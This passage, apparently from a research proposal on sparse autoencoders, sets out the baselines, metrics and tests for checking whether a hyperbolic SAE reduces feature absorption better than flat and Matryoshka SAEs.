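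The flat baselines should include a hierarchical SAE as well as an ordinary one. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption without curvature, and they had the best F1 score on SynthSAEBench. For designs with several dictionaries, such as HSAE, the size budget should count the latents in all of them. Each design also needs the same amount of tuning and several training runs, since some SAE scores vary considerably between runs.

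The main measures should be how well latents detect the known features, how often specific latents absorb general ones, and how much variance the reconstruction explains. Researchers should also report u for the trained SAE, because a model built in hyperbolic space may still end up almost flat. If general latents appear to lie nearer the centre than specific ones, comparing the real pairs with shuffled pairs would show whether that order reflects the hierarchy.

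The last step would be to train the same designs on a real language model and compare them on tests such as first-letter absorption and how much reconstructions change the model's predictions. To show that curvature helps, a hyperbolic SAE would need to beat both its own c = 0 version and a well-tuned Matryoshka SAE with the same m and k.
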